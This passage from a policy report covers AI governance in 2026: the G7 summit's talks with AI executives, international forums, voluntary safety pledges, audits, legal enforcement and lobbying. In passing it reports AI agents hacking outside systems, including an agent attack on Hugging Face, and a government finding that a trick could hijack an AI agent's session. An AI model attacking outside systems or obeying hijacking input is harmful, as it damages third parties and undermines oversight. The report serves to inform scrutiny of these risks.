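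The choice of leader would affect even the details of a single test, such as how many attempts a model gets at each of the forty networks. In an American body, American officials and companies would probably decide this and then consult the allies. In a forum of equal members, France or Canada could insist on a harder test, although Altman did not explain how his forum would reach decisions.

Some smaller companies saw the danger. Mensch told Politico that owning and enforcing the standards is a way to become unassailable in other countries (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). Riparbelli thought standards were the most realistic thing to agree on. Gomez told the gathering that democracies should produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the best, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026).

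The public knows the most about OpenAI's part in the lunch because OpenAI circulated Altman's remarks and Lehane briefed the press. Anthropic declined to comment. Lehane said countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum, but his job was to promote the idea. However, Gomez, a competitor, also described a consensus that "we need something".

### How governments responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to CNBC's sources. Macron promised a platform on which democracies would define standards, and planned a ministerial meeting for September. But he called the order against Anthropic "strictly nationalist" and pleaded forcefully for access to American models. He argued nobody would buy American AI if the US government might shut it off, according to Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress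 on broadening access*.

The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the restricted models, for example to strengthen their cyber defences. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron had discussed options with Amodei. Lehane described common standards as a pathway to continued access, which linked the scheme's aim to the companies' proposals. That link could weaken the standards, because a government that badly wants a model has little reason to insist on a test the model might fail.

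The lunch produced no binding commitments. In their written texts, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models. They also agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI, as Bitter notes. The wording resembles Altman's, but sherpas negotiate such texts before the leaders arrive, so his speech was probably not the source. OpenAI may have suggested the wording earlier, or officials and companies may use the same vocabulary. Dated drafts of the text, along with the papers that companies sent to the sherpas, would show where the wording came from.

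### After Evian

In September, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's American proposal (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). A week later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described talks with his G7 counterparts about an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

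The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, summarises the chair's statement. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release, and saw a need for a common way to share information about risks and incidents. They preferred existing bodies to a new one, including the international network of government AI testers, ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC, and the OECD's working party on AI governance. Developers and independent experts would help voluntarily.

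A high-level group to coordinate this work remained an option. The G7 currently handles the subject in four separate groups of digital officials, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and diplomats. A large company can send staff to each group and learn more about the whole than any one official knows. A single group with published minutes would help governments, as well as the small companies and charities that cannot send staff to all four.

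On 9 November, Canada's government published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which reaffirms a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. Five months after the lunch, governments had agreed on aims and discussed structures, but the forum Altman wanted did not yet exist.

### Accepting the offer but making it enforceable

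Two weeks after the lunch, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that the leaders should accept the companies' proposal, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and someone should enforce them. The companies wanted common standards mainly to avoid different rules in each country. Brookings considered this concern legitimate, but warned that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem while letting governments appear to act. It also wanted standards, checked by audits, for how the companies behave in the market, such as whether they give smaller developers access to computing power.

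Brookings offered two precedents. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which makes banks wary of dealing with those countries. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, agreed on stricter capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis, and national regulators enforced them on banks.

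The Basel model, which relies on national enforcement, fits AI better than a blacklist. Most leading Western developers are American, so a blacklist would require France or Japan to threaten the country whose models they want. National enforcement requires no such threat. The European Commission already has powers over frontier models and could use a G7 standard when judging whether a provider has tested properly. The United States would need a new law to give a federal regulator similar powers.

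Kirton reports that G7 members complied with 74% of their AI and quantum computing commitments from earlier summits, and with 91% of the digital commitments they made in 2025. Supporters of voluntary standards can cite these figures, but governments can easily keep undemanding promises. The Next Web notes that the G7's work on AI has so far produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable regulation. The figures also measure compliance by governments, so they don't show whether a developer would delay a profitable model because of a voluntary standard.

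### The UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe

The United Nations gave company employees a more formal role. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which worked from October 2023 to September 2024, had 39 members. James Manyika of Google co-chaired it, and the members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. All served in a personal capacity but kept their jobs, and a Google executive would find it hard to set aside Google's interests when discussing who should regulate the company.

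The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in 2025. The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than a promise to serve in a personal capacity. Its 40 members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The rules do not exclude company employees, but the affiliation limit stops one developer from filling the panel. That limit does not cover academics who depend on a company for research money or computing power, though members' disclosures would show those ties if published.

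The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking for about forty countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti asked for processes in which companies, researchers and civil society could genuinely take part, and urged the UN to set an example. A developer had a better chance of winning over a president at Evian, but in Geneva its staff could hear from countries that have no frontier developer and had no seat at the Evian lunch.

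At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, companies work through an official committee called Business at OECD. The committee's members are national business federations, so a company takes part by joining its own federation and offering an expert. The committee comments on drafts and attends many meetings, but governments decide by consensus. Trade unions have a similar committee. Because the G7 ministers intend to use the OECD's work on AI, comments on OECD drafts may now have more effect than a speech at a summit.

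Companies and civil society groups could observe the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, but in early 2023 the governments moved the drafting into a group that only states could attend. Several governments, including the United States, wanted the treaty to cover public authorities and leave out private companies unless a state chose otherwise. The final text requires every party to address the risks from private companies, but each party may either apply the treaty's obligations directly to companies or take other suitable measures. Developers thus got much of the freedom they could have asked for, even though they were absent from the drafting, because their own governments had argued for it.

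### Routes for Chinese companies

China does not belong to the G7, and no Chinese company was invited to its summit in Evian. At the earlier AI summits, Alibaba and Tencent attended Bletchley, and the Beijing developer Zhipu signed the pledges in Seoul. Chinese companies can also send engineers to SC 42 through China's national standards body and join the ITU as sector members. The two Chinese members of the UN's advisory body were academics.

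The Chinese government conducts some of its AI diplomacy through the World AI Conference, which meets every year in Shanghai. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) considers the separate diplomacy of the United States and China a year later. A Chinese developer that wants influence abroad may find the new organization easier to enter than any Western forum, but the developer would probably have to follow the Chinese government's position there.

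This separation limits what an Evian-style forum could achieve. Even if democracies agree on a test for dangerous cyber skills, a Chinese developer can still publish a model that fails the test, and anyone can download that model. Bitter concludes that excluding China leaves the G7's claim to universal legitimacy open to question. Amodei's coalition would accept this drawback to slow China down. Technical discussions of testing could include Chinese engineers, much as SC 42 already does, without giving them chips or access to American models.

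### Executives beside elected leaders

The seating at Evian bothered some observers more than the proposals did. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron sat between Amodei and Benioff. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that leaders treated the executives as peers, and that Altman met privately with many heads of state. Amodei, Altman and Wang each posed with Macron in the chair where a visiting president would normally sit. Altman, unlike Macron's party, cannot be voted out. Brookings described the executives as "sovereigns of intelligence" who came as indispensable partners, not petitioners.

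According to Kirton, the main reason for inviting AI developers was that no G7 leader is an expert on AI, and the release of Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked all the leaders by exposing weaknesses in their countries' cyber defences. As with European standards and the EU code, rules written without the developers might require something impossible or fail to address the real danger.

That is a good reason to hear from the companies, but not to seat their chief executives next to presidents. A company's safety researchers usually know more about its tests than its chief executive does, and government testers can say where the company's account is incomplete. The guests named in press reports include no independent scientists or civil society groups. Leaders could have heard the same technical advice from a mixed panel in the morning, then decided among themselves over lunch what to do about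 it.

The executives were also less powerful than they looked in the photographs. Amodei's best models were offline at the time because Trump, who sat opposite him, had ordered it. The other leaders had less power than Trump because they could not reverse his order or replace the models at home. Canada or Italy would probably strengthen their position more with a public testing institute and skilled staff than with a different seating plan, because their leaders could then check an executive's claims before agreeing to them.

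## Making voluntary safety commitments and showing they are kept

Governments often ask AI developers for voluntary commitments when they want something done before they can pass a law. Breaking such a commitment carries no legal penalty of its own. Companies can agree on one within days, but checking whether they kept it takes much longer, and vague wording can make it impossible.

### Drafting a pledge

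A company may write the first draft of a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft. Huang gathered support for it, and officials helped shape the text before the executives met Trump for lunch.

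Policy staff would normally show a draft commitment to their company's safety team, which knows what the company already does and what it could do by a given date. Lawyers then ask what would happen if the company fell short, and usually narrow the promise. Because every other signatory's lawyers do the same, the final text tends towards what the least willing company will accept.

| Wording | Pledge | What it leaves open |
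|---|---|---|
| "robust internal controls" | White House accord, 2026 | How well the controls must work |
| "areas like cybersecurity" | White House accord, 2026 | Which other dangers count |
| "appropriately transparent" | Seoul, 2024 | How much to publish, and who decides |
| "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | White House, 2023 | Whether any team gets more staff or authority |
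| "will aim to" | Follow-up to the accord, December 2026 | Whether missing the date breaks the promise |

Some of this vagueness is justified. A company should not publish a test result that would help someone make a weapon, and "appropriately transparent" allows it to withhold the result. But the phrase also allows a company to withhold a result because it is embarrassing. A drafter can avoid this by naming the exception, for instance "except details that would help an attacker".

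A clause about scope can greatly narrow a pledge. Seven companies signed the first White House pledges in July 2023. Their text, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, applied promises about particular models only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave GPT-4 and other models of the time as examples of that frontier, but did not make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant the latter, a developer whose new model was slightly weaker than a rival's could skip the promised tests without breaking its pledge. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

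### Making a promise checkable

The accord's third step is for each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to find out whether its safety controls work. A company could hire a friendly consultant for an afternoon and say it had done so. If the developer with the test on forty simulated networks wanted outsiders to be able to check its promise, it might write this instead:

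> By 31 December 2026 the company will hire an auditor that does no other business with it. By 30 June 2027, and every six months after that, the auditor will repeat the test on forty simulated networks with every model that the company has released or used internally since the last audit. It will also check that the company delayed the release of any model that took over more than ten networks. The company will publish the auditor's report within 30 days, marking and explaining each redaction.

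A journalist could now ask for the auditor's name on 1 January and for the first report at the end of July. But the new version covers only one test, so the company would need a similar paragraph for each of its other controls. Negotiating all those paragraphs with five competitors would be tedious, so a joint pledge might set only the dates and the duty to publish, and leave each company to list its own tests in an annex.

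Inside the company, each promise needs one named owner, an internal deadline some weeks before the public one, and a list of the evidence that will show the promise was kept. For the audit, the general counsel might be responsible for the contract and the head of the red team for the tests. The evidence would include the signed contract, the log of every test run and a dated record of any decision to delay a model. If the product team also needs the red team's signature before it can launch, the company is less likely to forget the test in the rush before a release.

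OpenAI failed to keep a safety commitment even though it had set a specific figure, according to a 2024 report by Fortune. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune's sources said that the team responsible never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Nobody had settled whether the team should get an equal part each year or most of it at the end, so the company was never clearly behind schedule. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

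### What became of the 2023 pledges

Besides the September 2026 accord, developers have made four main sets of promises.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | What outsiders can look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Testing, security, watermarks, public reporting and research | Whatever each company publishes |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Any developer | Eleven actions, from finding risks to protecting personal data | Answers to an OECD questionnaire |
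| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | A published safety framework with limits on severe risks | The frameworks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Leading developers and several Indian companies | Statistics on how people use AI; tests in more languages | Whatever each company publishes |

Wang and colleagues studied the first set in the most detail. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts or pays people who report security flaws. They searched each of the 16 companies' blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents, and gave the company one point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. An automated search helped them find documents they had missed.

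OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These companies are also large developers with many people to write such documents, so the result does not show that membership or the pledge made them behave better.

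The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged only about half of the available points.

These scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A zero for security could therefore mean that a company's protection was weak or that it sensibly chose not to describe it. A company could also earn a point by describing a practice that nobody outside had checked. Some of the low scores are harsh, because Apple signed in July 2024, five months before the search ended, and several other signatories build few models of their own and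 have few weights to protect.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to each company's role in the industry and publicly verifiable. For example, every signatory could publish a report after six months listing what it had done for each promise and what it would have done anyway. Knowing what a company would have done anyway matters most for judging a pledge, and it cannot be determined from Wang and colleagues' own scores.

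The G7's scheme comes closest to such a report. Since February 2025, the OECD has asked developers how they follow the G7 code, with questions on subjects including risk assessment, security, incidents and governance. It publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Because they all answer the same questions, readers can notice when one company describes its tests and another describes only its values.

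In the New Delhi commitments, companies promised to improve their tests in more languages and cultural settings and to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which would help governments study AI's effects on jobs. Neither promise would prevent a company from releasing a model that took over all forty simulated networks.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul pledges

Developers' pledges at the Seoul summit have had the most lasting effect, because they committed each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025. For each severe harm its models might cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company sets a threshold, a level of risk or ability it will not accept without strong safeguards. It also specifies which safeguards must be ready when a model crosses the threshold and names the people who decide. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy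 a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

The text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) also requires companies to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to this work. It does not specify how many people or how much computing power would be sufficient. Each company also sets its own risk thresholds.

Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a May deadline to replace it, but did not do so until August. Google's case was less clear-cut. In March 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without a report on its safety tests, and published the report some weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google had called the release experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so both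 sides could defend their reading.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept or set a level of capability at which they would stop development. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so companies could improve considerably by using practices that others already follow.

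A low score here means something different from a low score in the White House study. Stelling and colleagues graded the written plans against an ideal that no company had promised to meet. The scores also may not reflect a company's practices, since its engineers may be careful despite a thin plan, or nobody there may read an excellent plan written by a consultant.

Companies can also change their frameworks after people have come to rely on them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's framework used to commit the company to pause training a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone while others carried on would not make the world safer, and promised regular risk reports and outside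 reviews instead. The argument has some force, because one company cannot stop its competitors, but the promise still lasted only until it was likely to become expensive to keep. A company that wants people to trust its framework could announce any weakening several months before it takes effect, so that critics have time to respond while the old rule still applies.

### The White House accord of September 2026

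The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies, which had both signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

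Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
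4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The second step is to "empower" the internal team (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), which could mean the power to stop a release or only to send a memo. The fourth step is weaker at companies with a dominant owner. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who oversee him depend on him for their seats.

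The accord does not assign anyone to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also suggested that about ten people would watch over the arrangement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency with the most experience of companies that break public promises.

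Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after models had hacked outside systems. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, a signatory, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

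In early October 2026, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle fast-moving AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

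The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
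| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

These dates let outsiders see whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors will start a month before the companies must have standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The board committees may meet on the day those standards are due, when there will be little compliance to review. Their deadline is also the weakest of the five, since the companies only "will aim to" have the committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the five deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

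### Government testing and the confidential framework

A government can learn more about a model by testing it than by reading a company's promises. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, but no power to delay a release.

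In 2025, CAISI's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. By combining them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent, an attacker could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The voluntary arrangement worked well here because both sides wanted the same thing. It would face a harder test if CAISI found a danger that took six months to fix and a competitor was about to release a similar model.

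In 2026, the White House tried to make such reviews more systematic. On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to write, within 60 days, a framework for examining frontier models before release. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met to discuss the draft, which the administration did not plan to publish, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

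The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, using benchmarks that may be classified.

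During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment that logs all access, and the company's employees could use it only in limited ways. These restrictions could be among the framework's more valuable parts, since a dangerous model can do harm inside a company before any customer sees it.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses officials worry about. Those reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model or to the list of "trusted partners" who get early access. A small developer's lawyer needs the definition to advise on a release. Customers may also avoid a model that lacks the government's approval without knowing that it was never eligible for review, which developers of open models told Nolan they feared.

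The secrecy drew criticism from people who seldom agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He had a point, because any developer deciding whether to submit a model would remember the June export order against Anthropic. The company's models became available again only after it had worked with the government on their security.

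### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can publish findings that a government tester may keep confidential. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published two reviews of Anthropic. They concern automated AI research, one of the dangers that Anthropic's safety framework covers.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a second assessment, METR examined the risk report Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated this acceleration.

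A researcher scoring public documents against a rubric would miss this kind of error. They would see that the risk report discussed AI research and award the point. METR could compare the report with the company's own data, and it was free to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

On 10 November, five days after the first review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had reached its framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic may already have been preparing the statement.

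Readers cannot reproduce METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that the details could help others accelerate their own research. This is plausible, since a list of the methods that doubled a laboratory's speed would be very useful to its rivals. Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to keep such a list secret. Without the evidence, readers cannot judge whether "about twice as fast" is a cautious or generous estimate, or whether another expert would interpret the same data differently.

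METR helped by disclosing how important the missing evidence was. Companies could go further and let the evaluator state, for every redaction, whether it agrees with the reason and whether the hidden material would change a reader's conclusion. They could also show the full version to a second evaluator that promises to keep it confidential. Neither step would reveal a method to competitors.

### When a broken promise becomes a legal matter

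Under American law, a promise generally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, so a president usually cannot sue a company for breaking a pledge. The pledge can still matter in court once customers, investors or business partners have relied on it.

Consumer-protection law prohibits claims that mislead customers about something important to their choice. In 2020 the FTC settled a case against Zoom, which had advertised end-to-end encryption for video meetings although it held keys that could unlock them. Zoom paid no fine. Larger penalties tend to come later, if a company violates the order that settled its first case. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it told customers that independent auditors had approved its model when they had not.

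Securities law protects investors from false statements about facts that would affect their decisions. The mining company Vale had assured investors that auditors certified its dams as stable. In 2019 one of them, in Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of manipulating the audits and misleading investors, and the company paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023. Investors who sue usually have to show that a company misled them deliberately or recklessly, but the rules are stricter on companies when the statement is in a document used to offer new shares. Anthropic's statement about its threshold is in one of those documents, so its lawyers had more reason to get it right than they would for a blog post.

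Contract law applies to a voluntary safety commitment when the parties write it into a contract. A bank that buys access to a model can ask the developer to guarantee that it tested the model according to its published framework. If the developer gave that guarantee but skipped a required test, the bank could end the contract or claim damages without waiting for a regulator. Large customers, including governments, could use such guarantees much more than they do.

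A pledge can also help a victim whose lawsuit isn't based on the pledge, because it is evidence of what precautions the company considered necessary. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, though that case is based on California's computer-crime law. California's SB 53 goes further by fining large developers that break their own frameworks.

Lawyers have a reason to prefer vague pledges, because courts often dismiss phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning praise that no sensible investor would rely on. It is much easier to prove that a company missed a 30 June deadline for an audit than that its controls were not "robust". A company that promises an audit by a set date therefore accepts a real legal risk, and outsiders can reasonably take that as a sign that it intends to keep the promise.

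### Speed and enforcement

The main argument for voluntary commitments is speed. The six companies agreed on the accord in about a week, while the EU's code of practice took more than nine months and its technical standards are years late. But the companies then had to work out what they had agreed to do, which took up much of the time they had saved on negotiation. They needed another 65 days to add any deadlines, and their first minimum standards are due four months after the signing.

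Flexibility has produced clearer benefits. Wang and colleagues note that companies can use voluntary measures to try out different approaches. Developers did this with safety frameworks, which they began writing in 2023, before legislators knew what such frameworks should contain. California's law and the EU's code now require similar frameworks, and lawmakers could base those requirements on what companies had already shown to be practical.

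Enforcement matters most for the most expensive promises. Companies will often publish a document or pay people who find security flaws for the good publicity, since doing so is cheap. But a company that delays a profitable model for three months loses revenue, and it can also lose customers to a rival that signed the same pledge. Unless the rival faces a penalty for breaking the pledge, even a sincere company has a reason to judge its own test results too leniently. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar argument after the accord, calling for legal liability and regulation to change the race between developers.

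A pledge can also delay the law that would solve this problem. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of legislation. The accord's text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The task force is due to finish about two weeks after the January deadlines. By then it should know which of the six companies have hired an auditor, written their standards and convened their boards, and it could publish that list with its recommendations.

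## Lobbying lawmakers and answering public consultations

Companies that sign voluntary pledges also try to influence the laws that could replace those pledges. They can do this openly, by answering public consultations, or through meetings and donations that outsiders see only in part. Disclosures required by American and European rules mostly show who spent money and how much, and seldom what a company asked for.

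### What disclosure rules reveal

The table lists the main tools, roughly from the most visible to the least.

| Tool | What US rules reveal | What EU rules reveal | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation response | The full text, usually on a public website | The full text, usually on the Commission's website | Later conversations about it |
| Testimony | Written statements and recordings | Recordings of most parliamentary hearings | Private briefings before and after |
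| Registered lobbying | Quarterly spending, topics, institutions contacted and lobbyists' names | A yearly spending range, staff numbers, laws followed and many meetings | What the company asked for |
| Trade association | The association's own lobbying report | The association's own register entry | Which member pushed for a position |
| Funded research | Little, unless the researchers disclose it | The main funders of think tanks that register | Whether the company influenced the question or the findings |
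| Campaign spending | Donors to political action committees, but not to some nonprofit groups | National rules vary, and many ban or cap company donations | What the donor expects in return |

Testimony is useful because anyone can compare what an executive said in different years. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

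American lobbying reports cover only the federal government. Employees count as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. Mark Zuckerberg's dinner conversation with the House speaker, which led to the White House accord, does not have to appear in any report. In the EU, a company must join the Transparency Register before it can meet commissioners or senior officials. The Commission publishes these meetings, but often describes the subject in only a few words.

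A company can support a position through a trade association without putting its own name to it. *Generative Influence* (2026), by Tanglis and O'Grady of the consumer group Public Citizen, examined five years of US filings and found that the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than Microsoft (63) or Meta (55). OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House that year. The coalition's reports don't show which members asked for what.

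Research is the hardest of these tools to trace. A company can pay for a study and then cite it in a consultation response as if it were independent. Readers can check the study for a funding statement and ask whether the company saw the results before publication.

### The evidence in public comments

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Agencies also request information when they have no rule in mind yet. Critics worry that companies could use these consultations for "information capture", overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check.

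*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea. The researchers found 40 consultations on AI, run by 10 federal agencies, that had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. These consultations had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers kept 2,664 after removing comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), copies from mass campaigns, and files they couldn't process.

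A language model then extracted each citation and each commenter's name and employer. The researchers checked its output against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and compared how often different kinds of commenters cited each type, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited sources less often than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal texts more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

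More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and businesses were typical in this respect. 38 of the 779 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, produced about 55% of these self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

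Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They described businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for one policy, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who bring evidence from many sources and so leave more options open. The second label is generous, because the study did not examine what each citation was for, and an advocate can also cite many sources that all support one policy.

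The study also counted only citations, so a developer that described its own results on forty simulated networks without linking to a document would have added nothing to the count, although nobody else could have supplied those results. The business group included every kind of company, so its average may be a poor guide to frontier developers. The researchers could not measure whether comments changed any rules. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

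### Lobbying spending in 2026

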